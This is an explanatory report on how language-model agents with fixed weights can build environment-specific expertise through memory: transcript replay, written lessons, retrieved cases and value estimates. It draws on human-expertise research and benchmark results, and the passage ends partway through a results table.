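# Can deployed language model agents acquire expertise specific to their environment without weight updates?

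## When experience produces expertise

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps and observes the results. For example, it might query a database and use the result to choose its next query. Some agents work for months on one company's code or its customers' requests. A human employee doing this work learns things that general education doesn't teach, such as which of two similar records to trust. It is less clear whether an agent can do the same, because its model normally stops changing when the developer releases it.

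One such agent works at OpenAI. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a tool that answers employees' questions about the company's own data. The data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, and many of its tables look alike: some include logged-out users, some don't. In one case the agent had to filter for a particular experiment, and the only correct filter was an exact string that engineers had defined elsewhere in the company's systems. General skill in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, will not produce that string. Someone has to supply it or the agent has to find it, and it then has to be available the next time. So when a user corrects the agent, the agent offers to save the correction. On one question, about daily users of an image generator, the agent without its saved corrections was still working after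 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With them it finished in 1 minute 22. (That is a single question which the company picked for display, and it shows speed, not accuracy. The agent also reads table descriptions that staff wrote for it, so not everything it knows about the company comes from its own experience.)

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training, and they normally stay fixed after release. Its *context* is the limited amount of text it can read when producing its next output. *Memory* is anything saved outside the weights and read again in later tasks, such as full transcripts, short notes or programs. A *stateless baseline* is the same agent run on the same tasks with nothing carried over between them. An agent's *gain* is its score with accumulated experience minus its score as a stateless baseline.

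Developers could in principle keep training a model while it works. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks: this requires training infrastructure, new learning may wipe out old abilities, and every update needs new evaluation and safety checks. Most organisations therefore leave the weights alone and put whatever the agent should remember into files. In a human, by contrast, "the model is the memory", as Downes (2026) puts it in *What is agent memory?*, and its training never stops. An agent with fixed weights starts each session with no memory of earlier ones and has to rely on its notes.

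*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the psychology, defines expertise as domain-specific knowledge that comes from experience or training and leads to superior, reproducible performance. The definition requires performance because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without making accurate predictions. This report adapts the definition to agents and uses *environment-specific expertise* to mean better performance on new tasks in one environment that is caused by experience there and persists when the environment changes.

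The words "new tasks" in that definition exclude replay. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent memory, ran an agent through the same 97 simulated banking requests four times. In one condition, the agent received the correct sequence of actions for a request after each failure. Its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. This improvement is useful for a bank whose customers keep asking the same things, but an agent that has seen the answer to a request may only need to look it up. "Caused by experience" excludes general ability, which the stateless baseline measures. The last part of the definition concerns *drift*, a change in the environment that makes some earlier lessons false.

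*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) includes a small version of the database job in which all three parts can be checked. An agent answers 40 different questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The database has undocumented conventions: prices are stored in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods, and a column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. An agent that works these out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns.

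### Two traditions and one answer

Psychologists have argued for decades about when practice in a job makes people good at it. Two of them, Kahneman and Klein, had expected to disagree, but in 2009 they published a joint answer to the question of when professionals' intuitions deserve trust, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

Researchers in naturalistic decision making, Gary Klein's tradition, study experts at work and tend to admire them. The tradition grew out of research on chess masters, who immediately see strong moves that mediocre players often never consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Klein and his co-workers later studied commanders of firefighting companies, expecting them to compare two options. Instead, a commander usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would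 work, and then used it, adjusted it or moved to the next. Other researchers in this tradition interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive. The nurses could not at first say how, but careful questioning about particular cases revealed a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

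Researchers in Daniel Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, look for errors in judgment. The tradition goes back to a 1954 monograph by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians in almost every one, although the formulas used only part of the clinicians' information. Kahneman's experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army gave him his own reasons to believe this. He assessed candidates for officer training and left each interview convinced that he could foresee how the candidate would do, but figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt the same conviction after seeing the figures, and he named it the illusion of validity.

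The two men could agree because both accepted Simon's account of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. In Simon's words, intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If so, two conditions must hold before anyone can acquire skilled intuition.

The environment must contain valid cues, which are observable features of a situation that are reliably related to what will happen or what should be done. Buildings about to collapse and infants with infections very probably show early signs, whether or not anyone has identified them. There is probably no such public sign of a single stock's future price, because traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Philip Tetlock followed expert political forecasters for about fifteen years and found their long-range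 forecasts no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task rather than to the forecasters.

People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means prolonged practice with fast, unequivocal feedback. The practice needed varies enormously, from a few examples for a child learning to tell dogs from cats to perhaps 10,000 hours for a chess master. An environment can satisfy the first condition and fail this one. Skyscraper fires follow the laws of physics just as house fires do, but a crew facing a tower with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has had no chance to learn what that looks like.

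Larrick and Feiler add an example in which feedback explains much of the difference in expertise between two professions. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and they do this for years. On the days when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Clinical psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, and experienced clinicians do only marginally better than novices.

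### Chance, confidence and the edges of a skill

A high-validity environment can still have uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Klein count poker as high-validity because the best plays reliably improve the odds, even though a good player loses many hands. Skill in such a game is the ability to spot favourable bets. A few outcomes are therefore weak evidence of a player's skill, in poker or in any job where luck plays a part, and someone who wins by chance will be tempted to draw a lesson from the win.

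The player's confidence doesn't settle the matter either. People feel sure of a judgment when the information behind it is consistent, and redundant, flimsy information is often very consistent. Even experts can be overconfident. Larrick and Feiler cite an experiment in which information technology specialists and undergraduates answered questions about the specialists' field by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true answer. The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the answer less than half the time. An agent's written notes can lead to a similar mistake, because a rule drawn from one lucky success reads just like a rule confirmed by fifty cases unless the agent stored the evidence with it.

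People can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and regard as the normal case. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but unable to tell whether its stock is underpriced. Both tasks draw on the same knowledge, and they seem to the analyst to require the same skill. In a joint interview with Klein, Kahneman told McKinsey that "experts don't know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are". The two still disagreed in that interview about how far to trust intuition when a problem is nearly unique. Kahneman was more wary, while Klein thought that most business decisions, though far from high validity, have enough structure to make experience worth considering.

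When cues are weak, a consistent formula tends to be more accurate than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The formulas were often wrong too, and their advantage was largely that they gave the same answer to the same case every time, which people do not. Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this with 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality test profiles. He fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's own diagnoses, then compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate, even though they contained only the clinicians' own habits with the noise removed.

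### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can mislead even when it is fast and plentiful. Robin Hogarth's standard example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was infecting them by not washing his hands between patients.

Hogarth called such learning environments *wicked* because their feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the actions that produced them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the distinction more precise. It separates the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which that person applies the lesson, and compares the information in the two. For example,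 a manager might hire on the basis of a test. If the firm rejects everyone with a low score, the manager never sees how those people would have performed. If it gives its recruits excellent mentors, their good results are weak evidence for the test. And if the local university lowers its standards, the pool of applicants changes while the manager's rule stays the same. The paper still counts an environment as kind if its only flaw is random noise, although heavy noise can make prediction harder than some of these distortions do. The distortions in the manager's three cases are systematic, and more experience of a systematically distorted sample may not help at all.

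On this account, a changing environment is usually wicked, except when the learner could have predicted the changes from earlier experience, as with the seasons.

A database agent works in a partly wicked environment. A query with a misspelt column name returns an error within seconds, but a query that joins two tables wrongly can return a plausible total. Xu and colleagues describe such silent failures as a common problem at OpenAI. Their agent also studies employees' past queries. If an employee accepts a wrong total and reuses the query behind it, that query enters the company's history, where the agent may later find it and mistake it for established practice, much as the physician took each new case of typhoid as proof of his method.

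Hogarth and colleagues also discuss the "hot stove" effect. Someone who gets a bad result from an option avoids it afterwards and so, if the result was a fluke, never finds out. An agent with written memory can easily make this error. In one condition of the banking experiment, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded or failed, and after a failure Tablan and colleagues allowed it to record only what to avoid. The restriction is sensible because the agent couldn't know what the right action would have been. But if the agent follows a note against an approach that was actually fine, it won't try the approach again and discover the mistake.

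### What carries over to a language model

The condition about valid cues applies to any learner because it describes the environment. If nothing public predicts a stock's next move, no amount of stored experience will let an agent predict it. Software may be able to use weaker cues than people can, though, given how well formulas do with them. But a language model is not consistent in the way a formula is. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is why the benchmark behind the banking experiment scores agents on whether they succeed every time. An agent that can write programs can get around this by fitting a simple statistical model to its records, saving it, and running it on every new case.

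For agents too, the content of feedback matters as well as its speed. The banking agent reached 1.6 times the baseline's success rate when it was told only whether it was right or wrong, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Both kinds of feedback were free of error, which most workplaces can't provide.

Of the things human experts need, a long apprenticeship is the one language model agents are most likely to do without. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students begin with textbooks, which contain lessons from thousands of earlier cases, and refine that knowledge through practice. A language model has already learned from a large share of such text. It knows SQL and the usual ways of storing prices, so it may need to look at a particular database only once to learn that its prices are in cents.

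That head start makes results harder to interpret, because if the model could do the task anyway, a good score is not evidence that it learned from experience. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that on question-answering benchmarks, where a model already holds much of the relevant knowledge, interfering with an agent's stored experience made little difference to its behaviour. A fair test needs facts that the model could not have learned in training. Prior knowledge might also get in the way of learning, as it can in people. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which consumers who knew a lot about a type of product learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, until a cue indicated that the medicine was new.

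Reliance on explicit reasoning is a deeper difference from human expertise. In people, practice turns instructions into habit. A learner driver recites the steps, while an experienced driver performs them without thought and can hardly explain them. Notes cannot produce that change in an agent whose weights stay fixed, so it has to find and read the steps each time. This still fits Simon's description, in which a cue in the situation gives access to something stored, and that provides an answer. The agent just searches its notes where a person would recognize the cue. It can then check the answer against the case in front of it, much as a fire commander imagines how a plan would unfold before acting on it. People can inspect the agent's notes, and another model can use them, but they are likely to miss whatever the agent cannot put into words, as the nurses at first could not.

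Klein's doubts about checklists also apply to the banking agent, which saved its lessons as if-then statements. He told McKinsey that a checklist consists of such statements and supplies the "then", but that it takes expertise to judge whether the "if" has been met. A note that begins "when a customer disputes a charge" is useful only to an agent that can tell which conversations are disputes. Kahneman disagreed with Klein and thought checklists were most valuable where validity is low, as a guard against overconfidence.

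Finally, an agent can store its experience word for word, which no person can do, but this record can make it more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small language models all became more likely to repeat a failed tool call when the call and its error message were in the transcript. When the models always produced their most likely output, they repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Nearly all of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy text in the transcript, and very little came from the meaning of the error message. Larger models may well resist this better. Still, an agent that keeps a complete record of a mistake also needs some way to draw a lesson from it.

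### Four questions for any agent

Kahneman and Klein's test, with these adjustments, comes down to four questions about an agent and the place where it works.

1. **Are the cues valid?** In the product-review database they are, since the rule about cents holds for every electronics price until the migration. The answer can differ between two tasks in one job. An agent that learns to report last month's sales correctly has not thereby learned to forecast next year's.

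2. **How good is the feedback?** Speed is one part of it. It also matters whether the feedback is clear, whether it covers the options that the agent did not take, and whether the agent's own actions have distorted it.

3. **Does experience help on new tasks?** The comparison is with the stateless baseline, on tasks whose answers are not already in memory. If the cues are valid and the feedback is good but the gain is still close to zero, the fault lies with the agent or its memory. Where the environment is wicked, a poor result says much less about the agent. Hogarth and colleagues draw the same line between errors that belong to the person and errors that belong to the task.

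4. **Does the agent notice when its lessons stop holding?** Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to see that a situation is anomalous as one of the marks of authentic expertise. Human experts often lack it, because they fit new cases into old ways of thinking, and Asawa and colleagues found that agents, too, commonly held on to early false beliefs after feedback had shown their answers to be wrong. Some changes are easier to catch than others. When a migration renames a table, the next query fails and the agent has to look again. If the migration also converts a column of prices from dollars to cents, the old query may still run, and return an answer a hundred times too large.

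## How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

Given the same context, a language model with fixed weights always assigns the same probabilities to its possible next outputs. So an agent built on it can behave differently on Friday than on Monday only if the model reads different text or other software treats its outputs differently. The *harness*, the software that supplies the model's context, tools and memory, controls both.

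Suppose the agent working on the product-review database reports electronics sales a hundred times too high, and a user points out that those prices are in cents. The harness could save the whole exchange and show it to the model next time. It could save a one-line lesson, or the question with its corrected query as an example to imitate. Or it could record only that adding up the raw prices in this situation gave a bad result. Researchers have built agents that learn from each of these four kinds of record.

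### Replaying earlier attempts

The simplest harness keeps complete transcripts of past tasks and puts them all in the model's context before the next task. When the context is full, it drops the oldest transcripts.

The agent depends on *in-context learning*, in which examples or experience in a model's context change its behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers tested this in OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting instructions and examples for different tasks in the prompt, without training the model for each task (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

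The ability comes from training to predict text. Documents have conventions of their own, such as the layout of a table, and a model that picks these up from the start of a document predicts the rest better. In small models, researchers have found components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. This explains how a model can continue a pattern that it never saw in training. The same kind of copying may be why the small models in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated failed calls that were in their transcripts. Researchers understand much less about how large models infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

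Replaying earlier transcripts in an agent's context helps. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used replay as a baseline on WebArena, a set of working websites where an agent carries out users' requests. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had five attempts at each task. It succeeded 35.6% of the time with no memory and 41.4% with replay. In Zork 1, a text adventure game, replay raised its average score over 50 plays from 8.5 to 22.9. But the scores levelled off early, which Li and colleagues attribute to the agent relying on patterns it had already established and exploring less.

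Exploring is hard to do well from a transcript alone. The simplest form of the problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull gives information about only one machine, so the player has to weigh the best machine so far against others that might be better. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models had to play such games from a history in the prompt. The results were mixed, and on some games the models largely failed, though these were 2024 models and current ones may do better. The paper found it more promising to have the model suggest a short list of plausible options and let a standard bandit algorithm choose among them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) includes work on when adapting through the prompt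 is enough and when an agent needs an explicit algorithm of this kind.

### Written lessons

Transcripts are long, and most of what they contain won't be useful again, so a harness can save space by having a model write down the lessons from each attempt. *Reflexion* (2023) was an early and influential version of this method. After each attempt, the environment returns either a score or just success or failure. A model uses this to write a short text about what went wrong, and the harness adds the text to the context for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the method raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a more recent version that writes a new plan whenever the reward is zero and keeps at most three plans, so the lesson in each plan is lost after three more failures.

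Researchers disagree about whether such reflections help with anything except another try at the same problem. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *CASCADE* that reflections don't carry over between tasks. The WebArena results only partly support this. When Li and colleagues let the agent use only reflections from other tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 49% on a discussion forum and from 23% to 32% on a shop, but stayed at 31% on a map site and fell from 37% to 35% on GitLab, a site for managing code. The weakness of reflections is that the model has to guess why an attempt failed, and the harness stores the guess whether or not it is right.

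A model that keeps rewriting its notes may also destroy them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 updates, the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words) and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

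The paper's own method, ACE, avoids this by never letting a model rewrite the whole file. The notes are a list of short items, such as a strategy or a common mistake, each with counts of how often it has helped or harmed. A model in the role of Generator attempts a task with the list in its context and marks the items that were useful or misleading. A Reflector then extracts lessons from the attempt. A Curator turns these into a few additions or corrections, and ordinary code merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. In the product-review database, one item might be that electronics prices are in cents. If a migration changed the unit, that item's harm count should rise, provided the Generator marked it as misleading.

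In the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles. Its average score on AppWorld was 42.4% without notes. After practice on separate training tasks with known answers, it scored 59.4% on the test tasks. Practice without the answers, where the agent had only signals such as whether its code ran, brought it to 57.2%. An agent that began with an empty list and learned during the test itself reached 56.1%. (The 59.5% that the paper gives as its main result for learning during the test belongs to an agent that had already practised on the training tasks.)

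Without the separate Reflector, and with only one pass through the training tasks, the agent still gained 12.7 of the 17 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping detailed notes and editing them piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed guidance than with concise summaries, although they accept that some tasks need only a single rule. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the agent makes this choice itself, revising its procedure for keeping notes along with the notes. The paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks, with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

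### Retrieved cases

A case is one earlier problem together with the solution the agent tried. Because a case contains no general rule, the model has to work out which parts of it apply to the new problem. Case-based reasoning is much older than language models, and it closely resembles Simon's account of intuition as recognition.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses cases in an agent that researches questions on the web. Each case holds a task, the agent's plan for it and whether the plan succeeded, and the agent sees failures as well as successes. In one version, the harness converts task descriptions into lists of numbers and retrieves the cases whose numbers are closest to the new task's. In another, a small neural network learns to predict whether a case will help with a task, and the harness retrieves the cases that the network rates most likely to help.

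With three tries at each question, Memento scored 87.9% on the public questions of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. That score reflects the underlying OpenAI models and the search tools more than experience. The gain from adding cases is more informative, at 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on question sets unlike the ones that had produced the cases.

Similarity can mislead, though. A question about sales of headphones reads almost exactly like a question about sales of books, but only the headphone prices are in cents. *Online Boundary-Aware Memory for Case-Based Reasoning Agents* tackles this by looking for contrasting cases and storing rules that tell them apart. CASCADE, the system that Guo and colleagues built, learns from results which cases are worth retrieving. It treats every case as a slot machine whose payout depends on the problem at hand:

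1. A fixed search model finds the stored cases that most resemble the new problem.
2. A small network called a reranker reads the problem next to each of these cases and estimates how likely the case is to lead to a correct answer.
3. The harness adds a bonus to each estimate according to how uncertain it is, then picks the case with the highest total.
4. The language model reads the problem and the chosen case and writes an answer.
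5. The environment returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The reranker adjusts its estimates, and the harness stores the new problem and answer only if the result was 1.

The total in step 3 is θ·f + α√(fᵀA⁻¹f). Here f is the list of numbers the reranker uses to describe a problem and a case together, and θ holds the importance it has learned to give each number. The second term is a bonus for novelty. The matrix A accumulates the pairings tried so far, so the bonus is larger for a pairing unlike any of them, and α scales it. A case that the harness has hardly tried can therefore beat one with a slightly better estimate, θ·f. If the case fails, both its estimate and its bonus drop.

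The agent can fall short because no stored case fits the problem, or because a good case exists and the harness picked another. Guo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average shortfall tends to zero as tasks accumulate. The bandit rule reduces the second kind of error. The growing collection has to remove the first, which it can do only if future problems resemble ones the agent has already solved.

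The CASCADE experiments covered 16 tasks. Twelve required a single answer, such as a diagnosis, a legal charge or a database query. The other four required many steps and covered household chores, school science experiments, web research and questions about hospital records. The agent received problems in a stream and answered each one before learning the result, so its scores measure performance on new problems. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Averaged over all 16 tasks, CASCADE's success rate was 20.9% higher than that of the same models without memory.

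On the twelve single-answer tasks, the bandit rule added little. Always retrieving the most similar case gave an average of 63.8%, and learning which case to retrieve raised this to 66.7%. Learned retrieval helped more on some of the longer tasks. On the hospital records, where the agent had to write code using unfamiliar functions, it succeeded on 20.8% of questions without memory, 44.0% with the most similar case and 55.8% with learned retrieval. It also needed fewer rounds of debugging as it went on. For web research with live search, the corresponding figures were 50.6%, 53.3% and 66.5%.

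CASCADE does train its reranker, a network small enough for a consumer graphics card, but the language model's weights stay fixed. A more serious limit is that the agent must sometimes succeed unaided before it has anything to store. With the smallest Qwen3 model, every method failed at recommending medication. CASCADE also discards its failures, and nobody has yet tested it over much longer periods, when old cases would pile up.

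### Values estimated from past outcomes

In the mechanisms so far, a model reads its experience and interprets it. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL) replaces that interpretation with a calculation. After each attempt, an evaluator language model scores every step, on WebArena from −3 (certainly harmful or useless) to +3 (certainly useful). The harness then adds the discounted scores of later steps to each step's own score. It stores this total, called the *return*, with the action and a short description of the situation.

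When the agent reaches a similar situation, the model proposes a few actions and gives each a probability. The harness looks up about ten similar moments from the past. Their average return is the baseline, and an action's *advantage* is its own average return minus that baseline. The harness then adjusts the probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × advantage)

The sign ∝ means the harness rescales the results to add up to 1. Li and colleagues prove that this formula exactly maximises the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the model's own probabilities. A larger β makes the penalty smaller.

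Suppose the model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Their past returns average 0.2 and 0.8, and the baseline is 0.5, so their advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. The JitRL formula multiplies each advantage by β. If β is about 3.3, this gives −1 and +1, whose exponentials are about 0.37 and 2.72. Multiplying these by the old probabilities gives 0.26 and 0.82, which rescale to 0.24 and 0.76, so the second action is now more likely. Some accounts of this kind of rule divide by β instead, and in their notation the same update has a β of 0.3. In JitRL's notation, a β of 0.3 would move the probabilities only to 0.66 and 0.34.

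In practice, JitRL first divides every advantage by the largest absolute advantage among the options. Advantages of −0.3 and +0.3 become −1 and +1, and a β of 1 then gives probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. But −0.01 and +0.01 would also become −1 and +1, so a trivial difference could shift the agent as far as a large one. The average also doesn't reflect the number of attempts, so one lucky success can count as much as several consistent ones.

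In a WebArena task that involved finding customer reviews in a shop's administration pages, the model was initially more likely to choose the "Catalog" menu, but the reviews were under "Marketing". The adjustment cut the probability of choosing "Catalog" over "Marketing" from 55% to 27%. For some commercial models, these probabilities aren't available, so the harness prompts the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each option.

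Li and colleagues compared JitRL with replay and Reflexion on WebArena and three text games, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average success rate over five attempts at each WebArena task and the average score over 50 plays of each game.

| Method | WebArena | Library | Zork 1 | Zork 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.6% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Replayed transcripts | 41.4% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
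| Reflexion | 41.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| JitRL | 47.0% | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

All of these agents repeated the same tasks and games, so the table mostly measures improvement with practice at a known problem. In a separate test, JitRL could use only memories from other WebArena tasks. Compared with using no memory, this raised its score by 19 percentage points on the forum, 14 on the shop and 11 on the administration pages, but by less than 5 on the map and less than 2 on GitLab. The memories therefore helped with new tasks too, though plain transcripts did almost as well on the administration pages.

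Most of the gain came from the retrieved information itself, not from how the harness used it. On the administration pages, the agent succeeded on 39.5% of attempts with no memory, 48.4% when the researchers put the retrieved information into the prompt, and 52.3% when the harness used the same information to change the probabilities instead.

JitRL can only choose among actions that the model proposes now or has tried before. It also finds similar situations by comparing text, which works poorly for chess positions. *OLIVIA* (2026) takes a related approach but adds a small layer that learns to score actions from the model's internal representation of the situation.

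### When the verdict is wrong

A transcript can be useful even without a judgment of whether the task succeeded, because it records facts such as column names and error messages. Memento and CASCADE require a success or failure signal for each task, and JitRL requires a score for every step. ACE can work with whatever information about the outcome its Reflector receives, but the quality of that information affects how well it works.

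Zhang and colleagues showed this with two financial tasks, labelling terms in company filings with one of 139 categories and answering questions by calculation. When the agent learned during the test and saw the correct answer after each question, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% on labelling and from 67.5% to 76.5% on calculation. Without the answers, it still reached 78.5% on calculation but dropped to 67.3% on labelling, below its score with no notes. An agent has some chance of checking its own calculation, but a wrong label produces no error message. The method tolerated a fair amount of bad reflection. In a test with deliberately harmful lessons, it fell below the baseline only when every update was harmful.

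False verdicts do the most damage to an agent that is still weak. If a judge approved every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, an agent that is right 80% of the time would store 82 supposed successes from 100 tasks, and 2 of them would be false. The agent on the hospital records, which was right about 21% of the time before it had any memory, would store 29, and 8 of them would be false. The problem didn't arise in the actual experiment, because the agent learned from the same verdicts that determined its score. A new agent in an unfamiliar company is likely to be closer to the weaker agent, which is also the one that most needs experience to learn from.

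The agent can recover from some of these errors. If a false success keeps leading to failures, CASCADE's reranker can learn to avoid it, and ACE's counters can expose a harmful note. Both corrections work only if later verdicts are more accurate than the first. JitRL dilutes a bad score by averaging it with others, and the proof that its estimates converge to the true values assumes that errors in the returns cancel out over time. An evaluator that regularly approves a plausible but wrong query breaks that assumption, and the agent will choose the wrong query more and more often.

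## Six jobs with hidden regularities

Some of the agents described so far repeated the same tasks, and others worked on largely unrelated problems. Neither arrangement is a good test of whether an agent is learning about its environment, so Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench to test this. It has 301 problems in six sequences, one for each job: answering questions about a database, fixing bugs in software, mapping radio transmitters, forecasting furniture sales, estimating survival from medical studies, and playing poker. An agent works through each sequence in order, and each job has regularities that the agent isn't told about.

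### What makes a job learnable

A job must meet three requirements to enter the benchmark. First, agents must start well below the maximum score because their training did not supply the facts they need. Second, the job's problems must share some structure that an agent can discover and reuse, such as the habits of a poker opponent. Third, early problems must yield information, such as error messages or scores, that helps with later ones.

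The requirements about structure and information closely resemble Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which are valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. The headroom requirement, which has no counterpart in their account, is meant to separate learning from general ability. In an August 2026 talk about the benchmark, Asawa said that a stronger model should score higher only if it also learns better. Asawa also said the team could not simply string together problems from an existing test, because solving one mathematics competition problem hardly helps with the next.

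Two authors reviewed each job, and then two or three specialists in its field read the written design. The specialists judged whether the job resembled real work, whether knowledge from early problems would be useful later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each spent about two hours per round of review. The specialists did not do the jobs themselves, and the benchmark's makers are still working on human scores for some of them, so nobody yet knows how quickly a competent analyst would learn the same database.

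### Measuring what experience adds

For the stateless baseline, the researchers reset the agent after every problem. They then calculate the gain separately for each problem *t*:

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(stateless)

A hard question is hard for both versions of the agent, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of difficulty. The six jobs use different units, though, from database queries to poker winnings. To average across them, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room that the agent had for improvement:

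normalised gain = (average with experience − average stateless) / (maximum − average stateless)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 has improved by the same 0.15, but its normalised gain is 75%.

A weak agent can have a large gain and still do the job badly, so the benchmark also reports a normalised reward, which replaces the agent's own baseline with a fixed one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without memory.

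The researchers set the maximum for poker by simulating an expert who already knew every opponent's strategy, and for the medical studies by working out the best possible estimates. For the other four jobs, the maximum is a perfect score, which may be impossible to reach. On the database job, for example, it would require answering all 40 questions without running any queries. Where a perfect score is impossible, a normalised gain of 25% is more than a quarter of what an ideal learner could achieve.

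### One database, before and after a migration

The database holds Amazon reviews and product data for office products, electronics and musical instruments, with 50,000 products from each group. The researchers disguised it by shortening the column names, so that "price" became "prc", and giving the tables uninformative names, such as "g2_reviews" for the electronics reviews. They also made the groups differ, with no table of product attributes for electronics and no table of categories for musical instruments, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. One column, an outdated 30-day average rating, is a decoy and exists for only 30% of office products.

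A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 exploratory queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. To answer question 8, for example, an agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and the "vrf" column needs one query and scores 0.93. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a stateless agent would need two or three, which would still give it at least 0.80. In practice the stateless agents did much worse because they often scored 0, and much of the benefit of experience came from avoiding those zeros.

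After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They tell the agent that this has happened, but it has to find out what the migration did:

- Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, while the old price column stays where it was.
- Office products get a new text column for verified purchases, but only 70% of the reviews have an entry in it.
- Musical instruments get separate year and month columns for reviews, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear.
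- The attributes table for musical instruments loses some rows and gets the suffix "_legacy", and a new table takes its place.

Only the renamed table is sure to produce an error when the agent runs an old query. The old price column still returns prices, and the old timestamps still return a count of reviews, which is now too low. The agent learns from the verdict that its answer was wrong, but not which belief caused the mistake. A simple rule such as "use the newest column" works for prices but would miss 30% of the office reviews.

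Experience helped a great deal here. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.21 per question without experience and 0.55 with it when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model with its full history in context went from 0.16 to 0.38. GPT-5.4 with ACE, the itemised notes described earlier, rose only from 0.14 to 0.20.

### Keeping everything or taking notes

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory, using models released between December 2025 and April 2026. The simplest method, "full context", replays everything that has happened so far. With the notepad, the model updates its own notes at each turn. Mem0 is a program that extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and condense it as it grows. The table gives averages over the six jobs, with 95% intervals from five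 runs, and the cost of one run through all six.

| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
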